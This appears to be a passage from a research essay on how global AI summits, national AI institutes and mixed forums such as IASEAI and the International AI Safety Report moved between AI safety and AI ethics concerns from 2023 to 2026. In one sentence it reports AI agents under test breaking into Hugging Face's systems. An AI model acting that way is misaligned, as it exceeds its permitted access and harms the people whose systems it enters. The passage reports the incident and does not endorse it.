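France changed the format as well as the subject when it hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with India as co-host. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the event to the annual United Nations climate conferences and calls it a successful fundraiser. *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025) describes something closer to a technology fair, with corporate side events and a DJ. President Emmanuel Macron advertised French electricity to AI companies with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Macron used the event to present France as Europe's leader in AI.

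Researchers from both communities attended the Paris summit. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* lists Bengio, Stuart Russell and FLI's Max Tegmark, as well as Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Their presence had little visible effect on the joint statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of its signatories. Its six priorities were access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. The statement had one short paragraph on trust and safety, which commended the previous summits and then turned to transparency and the integrity of information.

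A comparison of the three joint texts shows how the specific concerns of each community disappeared:

| Text | Names bias or fairness | Names loss of human control or oversight | Agreed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministerial statement | No | Yes | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris statement | No | No | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

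All three texts mention human rights, and governments can support work on bias without using the word "bias". But vague language made it harder for either community to hold a government to any commitment.

Safety researchers strongly criticised the Paris summit. Bengio wrote that world leaders had missed the chance to take major risks seriously, as Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported. FLI urged countries not to sign the summit statement. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accuses the organisers of ignoring the promises made in Seoul, and the statement indeed contains no thresholds. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase civil-society groups had used to criticise the Bletchley summit.

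Ethics researchers were unhappy for other reasons. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute, told Davies that the statement didn't deal adequately with real-world harms or with inequalities between countries. Müller and Spielkamp, who run AlgorithmWatch, criticised the enthusiasm for ever larger models that consume water and energy and benefit a handful of companies in *AI Action Summit in Paris*. AlgorithmWatch had also objected to Bletchley's focus on the frontier, but removing that focus evidently wasn't enough to satisfy them.

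Ethics researchers did get more out of Paris than safety researchers. Müller and Spielkamp welcomed the attention to AI's environmental costs, and the statement covers working conditions and market concentration. One delighted commentator repeated the distraction argument in Tech Policy Press' *AI safety met the guillotine in Paris. Good riddance* and regretted that Britain hadn't helped marginalise existential risk by signing. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI defended the event, saying the right people were talking to each other even if the official actions brought no tangible progress.

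Britain gave national security as its reason for not signing. The United States also refused, without giving a specific reason, but Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists removing "ideological bias" from AI as one of four priorities. That phrase usually refers to the political slant of a model's answers, while ethics researchers who study bias mostly focus on unequal treatment.

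Safety researchers soon had a replacement when Tegmark organised a meeting in Singapore in late April 2025. Experts there agreed on areas of work to prevent loss of control and easy access to bioweapons. Tegmark said the mood was "exactly the opposite of Paris", according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025). Although such a meeting can keep research going, it has no power to commit governments to anything.

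### New Delhi and the politics of access

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, moved furthest from the small meeting at Bletchley. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 participants, about 4,000 times Bletchley's attendance. The preamble to the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) begins from the idea that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits.

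The United States and Britain were among the 88 countries that endorsed this declaration, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three more had joined within days, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The text was easy to accept. The results listed in Millennium Post's *AI for All* include a voluntary charter on affordable access and, for trust and safety, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

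The companies' promises changed even more. In Seoul they had promised not to build systems whose dangers they couldn't mitigate. The voluntary commitments covered in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) instead concerned data on how people use AI and how it affects jobs. These commitments would help labour researchers, but they don't limit what a company may develop.

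The New Delhi summit could count as a move toward AI ethics if ethics includes every question about who benefits from the technology. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* credits India with making room for the needs of countries outside the West and supporting locally relevant innovation, but finds the declaration weak on human rights. Tech Policy Press' *India’s AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle* reports a rough keyword search of the agenda, which found words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" everywhere, while "bias", "discrimination", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main sessions. Titles are a crude measure, since a session on scale might still discuss surveillance, but they suggest that the agenda followed the host's priorities more than those of either research community.

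Rights groups didn't feel the summit had become theirs. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) calls the engagement of civil society and affected communities "woefully absent from the start". Alanoca and Okolo describe criticism of corporate capture and the physical exclusion of civil society. Before the summit, AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* asked whether groups that try to hold technology companies to account should take part in the series at all.

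### Who holds the pen?

A host government can change a summit's focus even when the participants' views stay the same. It chooses the title, which ministers use to plan their speeches, and decides whom to invite and who speaks in the main hall. Its officials also write the first draft of the joint text, so other governments spend their time editing a document built around the host's priorities. A delegation may add a sentence about its own concerns, but it will rarely refuse to sign because a subject is missing.

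The signatures fit this account. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 also signed the Paris statement. France and India signed both, and each hosted a summit after Bletchley where frontier risk was a minor subject. So many governments are unlikely to have independently decided within 15 months that loss of control no longer mattered. Safety also remained prominent at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, but not in Paris, where Britain was no longer a host.

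Researchers hadn't lost interest either, since the number of safety papers was growing while the summits moved away from the subject. An academic conference has hundreds of authors and reviewers, so its focus would be hard to change that sharply in one edition.

Competition between countries is the main rival explanation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, cheap model shortly before the Paris summit, and governments feared falling behind. Perhaps any host would have turned to investment by 2025. Competition and the host's choice probably reinforced each other, because Macron had more to gain from promoting France when other countries were also courting AI companies.

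The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, might help separate these explanations. If Switzerland puts safety or human rights first while countries are still competing hard, the host's choice matters a great deal. If growth dominates again, national competition is the better explanation. A prominent accident before then could change the agenda under any host, which would make the result harder to interpret.

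### The institutes lose "safety" from their names

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. According to the chair's summary, the institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

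A Conservative government set the institute's original remit, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 narrowed it. The new remit excluded bias but still covered loss of control. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, so British safety researchers kept much of their work even though the institute had dropped "safety" from its name.

The American institute changed in a similar way. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed it, had sent its outside partners a new cooperation agreement. In it, NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of partners, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In an earlier version, NIST had encouraged work on discriminatory behaviour related to gender, race, age or wealth. Partners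 who depend on the agency's goodwill could easily read the new wording as advice about what to propose, even though it is not a ban on research.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the center kept the job of testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk, and asked the center to evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks.

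Both communities therefore lost their place in official vocabulary, but safety researchers could still present a test for dangerous capabilities as a security measure. Researchers who study discrimination in hiring or policing had no similar option, particularly in the United States, where the government had come to treat their subject as a political opponent's cause.

### September 2026

Catastrophic risk returned to high-level politics in 2026, but outside the summits. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's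 suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Two weeks later he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

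The United States also agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement used the plainer "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Advanced AI was back on the agenda within 20 months of Vance's speech, though the U.S. president still opposed binding limits.

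No ethics group or safety non-profit was a party to the accord, which a government and six companies signed, and the dialogue with China is between two governments. At Bletchley, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League could at least argue with ministers in person. Safety researchers may still get a role, since outside audits and embedded evaluations need people who can test advanced models. Ethics researchers have a weaker claim to those jobs unless the audits also cover effects on workers, customers and the public.

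### Has existential risk become a party issue?

American governments have treated AI policy as a partisan matter. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order combined reporting rules for the most powerful models with measures against discrimination. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they called a source of left-wing ideas, and Trump repealed it within days of taking office. The repeal ended the safety reporting rules as well as the measures against discrimination, although the Republicans' complaint applied more naturally to the latter.

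Voters and legislators are less divided. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life, but views on regulation differ* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in earlier surveys. The question was about AI in everyday life, so someone thinking of lost jobs and someone thinking of extinction could give the same answer.

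Votes in legislatures have the same limitation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some of those laws dealt with discrimination or children's safety, and others with catastrophic risk, so senators could reject the moratorium for different reasons. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement, which doesn't require shared fundamentals.

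Each party is also divided over catastrophic risk. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed a bill on it in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. In September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the same month Trump dismissed guardrails. The word "safety" became more partisan after 2023, at least in Washington, but there is much less evidence that fear of losing control of AI became more partisan.

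## Which forums have stayed mixed, and how?

Since the dispute of 2023, people from AI ethics and AI safety have kept working together in the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) and on the International AI Safety Report. But IASEAI has held only two conferences, and the Report's second edition dropped several of the ethics community's subjects, so neither is a clear case of a forum that resisted drift.

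### Who runs IASEAI, and who pays for it?

IASEAI came out of the Bletchley summit. Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee that began work in May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group and IASEAI affiliate. Cooperation between governments was stalling, so the founders wanted to give civil society a worldwide voice for safe and ethical AI. IASEAI now has more than 2,000 members.

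Safety researchers hold the top jobs at IASEAI. Its president, Russell, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its interim executive director runs the center day to day, according to the profile *Mark Nitzberg* on the website of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The steering committee was broader, if the unofficial list in doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* is accurate. It included Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson, who study AI's social and political effects, as well as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Yoshua Bengio.

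Ethics researchers also sit on IASEAI's council, which develops its policies. They include Sasha Luccioni, who measures AI's environmental costs, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Margaret Mitchell. In 2023 Mitchell and her co-authors accused FLI of fearmongering over its call for a pause in AI training. She now helps guide an association that FLI funds, so at least one leading participant in that dispute was willing to share a forum afterwards. But all three are on the committee for community, and the balance could be different in IASEAI's work on research, policy and education.

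The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is IASEAI's main known funder. Its page *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists $1.85 million for general support, and a 2026 page of the same name lists another $1.95 million. Together the two grants exceed the $2.6 million that the MacArthur Foundation reported giving the Partnership on AI since 2017. General support leaves IASEAI free to choose its subjects, but the money would be hard to replace. FLI also sponsored the first two AIES conferences and had stopped by 2024. If it withdrew from IASEAI, the association would probably lose a far larger share of its budget than AIES did.

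### Two conferences in Paris

The first conference met at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in February 2025. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peacebuilding, describes ten of the speakers, and by a rough count the two communities were equal:

| Main subject | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Safety and loss of control | Yoshua Bengio, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark |
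| Social effects and ethics | Kate Crawford, Margaret Mitchell, Maria Ressa, Joseph Stiglitz |
| Other | Amandeep Singh Gill on global governance, Geoffrey Hinton on whether AI understands |

The specialised tracks were less balanced. ICT4Peace mentions global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and the control of real systems. Four of the six are typical subjects of safety research, and none is mainly about discrimination or labour. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that organisers balanced the main stage more carefully than the tracks where researchers present their own work.

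A representative of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group, also thought the audience leaned toward safety, writing in CAIP's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the conference "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". But the representative was complaining about the absence of people who doubt the need for regulation, not of ethics researchers. CAIP may have been using "safety" for both communities.

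The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris (Werner, 2026, *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*). Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026) reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. The programme still included ethics. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on human values and social norms, with talks on an index of AI and human rights and on a survey of how far countries' AI policies respect democratic values. Another speaker came from WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses.

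That session would have fitted easily into FAccT, so it doesn't show that the two communities talked to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name IASEAI as an existing effort to bridge the two fields, but Roytburg and Miller found that its call for papers still tended to place safety and ethics in separate tracks. They were writing in autumn 2025, so later calls may be arranged differently.

IASEAI publishes accepted papers as formal proceedings through AAAI, each with a permanent identifier, so authors get a citable publication. The lack of one may keep safety researchers away from mixed venues. Roytburg and Miller's paper is on pages 650 to 663 of the 2026 volume, so the volume probably contains several dozen papers. That is enough for a first count of safety and ethics work, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

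Even a balanced count would be weak evidence about drift, because drift can only be measured by comparing two dates. IASEAI is about two years old. AIES also looked mixed at about that age, in January 2019, and its organisers changed their description of the conference in the next call for papers.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report have to produce one text together, which demands more of them than a conference does. Britain commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

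The first edition has 96 named contributors. A writing group drafted the chapters, and senior advisers commented on them. The European Union, the OECD, the United Nations and 30 countries nominated a third group of experts. Governments could comment but couldn't dictate the content, and Bengio had final responsibility. The writing group included Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems for discrimination and other failures, and Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are well-known critics of the claim that AI is likely to escape human control. Russell and Hinton, who take that danger seriously, were also senior advisers.

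Three features made it easier for such people to work together. First, the writers summarised research and made no policy recommendations, so nobody had to agree on what to ban or fund. Second, they included disagreements in the text. For example, they reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest chance but deserves attention because it would be so severe. Third, the Report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent any individual contributor's views.

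The disclaimer makes it easier to take part, but it also makes the list of names weaker evidence of agreement. Narayanan's name on the list doesn't mean that he accepted the section on loss of control or that the writers took his advice. A critic could repeat Young and colleagues' complaint about FAccT, that respected dissenters lend authority to work they would never endorse. That risk is smaller here because readers learn from the text itself that experts disagree, though they rarely learn who holds which view.

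### Did the Report neglect bias?

The 2025 edition has a section on bias, beside the one on loss of control. It covers discrimination by race, gender, age and disability, and the difficulty of reducing bias without sacrificing accuracy or privacy. Other sections cover workers, privacy and the environment. Roytburg and Miller cite this edition when they complain that major safety reports concentrate on controlling AI and preventing extinction, and mostly ignore bias and fairness. Its contents don't support the claim about bias and fairness.

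The first half is more convincing, since the last part of the 2025 edition covers technical methods for managing risk. It has much less on the remedies ethics researchers often prefer, such as giving affected people a say in whether an organisation should use a system at all.

The charge fits the second edition, published in February 2026, much better:

| Type of risk | Sections in 2025 | Sections in 2026 |
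|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Effects on society | Labour market; unequal research capacity between countries; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

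The writers dropped the sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright and market concentration after narrowing the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. British officials had made a similar choice for Bletchley. If cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control count as the safety community's main subjects, their share of the sections rose from three of 13 (23%) to three of eight (38%).

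The Report's contributors changed less than its contents. Narayanan, Nelson and Kapoor worked on both editions. Raji isn't among the 2026 writers, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has published in both AI ethics and AI safety, joined them. The Report therefore seems to have kept a mixed group of authors while its contents moved toward safety, at least in raw terms. Safety's share of the two fields' papers also rose steeply over this period, so the Report may not have moved relative to those papers. Section headings are also a crude measure, because a chapter on jobs or crime can still cover discrimination. Still, the headings show that including critics didn't protect the subjects they care about once the scope had changed.

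### Two statements in the autumn of 2025

Signing a statement is a looser form of cooperation. On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, according to the campaign's press release (2025). The organisers included the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The trade site Electronics Media reported that more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations soon endorsed the call.

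The organisers wrote it to appeal to both communities. They named engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, disinformation and human rights violations as dangers. Their examples of possible red lines included social scoring, mass surveillance and AI that copies itself without permission. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, as did Ressa and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had both spoken about social and economic harms at IASEAI's first conference. But Ressa and Stiglitz aren't AI ethics researchers, and few of the best-known signatories are.

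"Red line" can also mean different things to people who sign the same text. Access Now wanted governments to ban a particular use of AI, facial recognition for mass surveillance. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, supported hard limits on what AI agents are capable of, in a keynote that Communications of the ACM covered. A government could adopt either without the other. The two groups would discover their disagreement only when someone drafted the treaty.

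A month later, in the Statement on Superintelligence, FLI called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. The other signatories were politically diverse, from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden, but few of them were AI ethics researchers. Researchers who regard superintelligence as a distraction had little reason to sign, since FLI mentioned no present harm that the ban would reduce.

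Someone can sign a statement in a few minutes, without meeting the other signatories or taking anyone's place. A shared conference demands more because the communities have to divide a fixed number of talks, judge each other's papers and come back the following year. The signatures are therefore fair evidence that some people in both communities accept common goals, but weak evidence that they could run a forum together.

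### Design choices that might keep a forum mixed

Most advice on keeping a forum mixed is untested. The best-supported idea is to organise the work around a shared problem. For the International AI Safety Report, that problem was summarising the evidence, as governments had requested. AIES had another in its 2025 session "Alignment with Whom?", and papers that bridge the two fields often address which values a system should follow. These cases show that a shared problem can bring people together, though perhaps only those who already wanted to work with the other side.

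Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend this approach over trying to reconcile the communities or their philosophies directly. They expect joint problems to bring the communities into contact, but they don't study that contact because doing so would take anthropological or sociological research. Their data can show which subjects are promising for a forum, but not whether people who meet over such a subject keep coming back.

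Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as one that tests both a model's resistance to jailbreaking and its fairness between groups. Suppose two chatbots each refuse 98% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuse 3% of harmless requests in standard English. When harmless requests are in a regional dialect, the first still wrongly refuses 3%, but the second wrongly refuses 15%. The two would score equally on an ordinary jailbreaking test, but the second would score worse on the joint benchmark. Engineers and fairness researchers would then have a reason to solve the problem together. This is still a proposal, and it suits technical fairness research better than the question of whether anyone should deploy the chatbot.

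There is some evidence that recording dissent helps keep forums mixed. The Report described the range of expert opinion, and several critics worked on a second edition. In the European Union's expert group, by contrast, Thomas Metzinger took the dispute over red lines to a newspaper. Two cases can't establish a rule, especially since Metzinger also stayed until the end. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest going further, with formal debates and workshops in which each side looks for weaknesses in the other's approach. There is no evidence yet on whether such events increase or reduce trust between the communities.

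The evidence that having several funders keeps a forum mixed is only circumstantial. The Partnership on AI has money from companies and foundations, and its membership has stayed mixed, but its balanced board and large staff may also have helped. If FLI remains IASEAI's main supporter and the programme stays balanced for several more years, a diverse set of funders may matter less than it seems.

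Appointing chairs in pairs, one from each community, is untested. AIES has long had programme chairs from several disciplines, but chairs from different disciplines can belong to the same community, as when a philosopher and a computer scientist both work on fairness. The share of safety papers at AIES was about as low in 2025 as in 2018. Chairs can also do little if one community submits almost nothing.

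Roytburg and Miller also want joint tracks, review panels drawn from both fields, and events for doctoral students that require technical and social scientists to write together. The writing requirement would guarantee some collaboration but exclude students who can't find a partner. The closest evidence on the review panels comes from Laufer and colleagues' survey, in which FAccT members were lukewarm about mixed review's effect on quality.

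Mixed review would be the easiest of these proposals to test properly. NeurIPS organisers have twice had two committees judge the same sample of papers to see how much acceptance depends on luck. IASEAI could send a sample of its submissions to both specialists and a mixed panel. If the mixed panel accepted a similar share of papers from each community, and authors found its comments as useful as the specialists', organisers would have a good reason to adopt mixed review. If the panel mainly rejected technical safety papers or critical social research, mixed review would push out researchers the forum needs to stay mixed.
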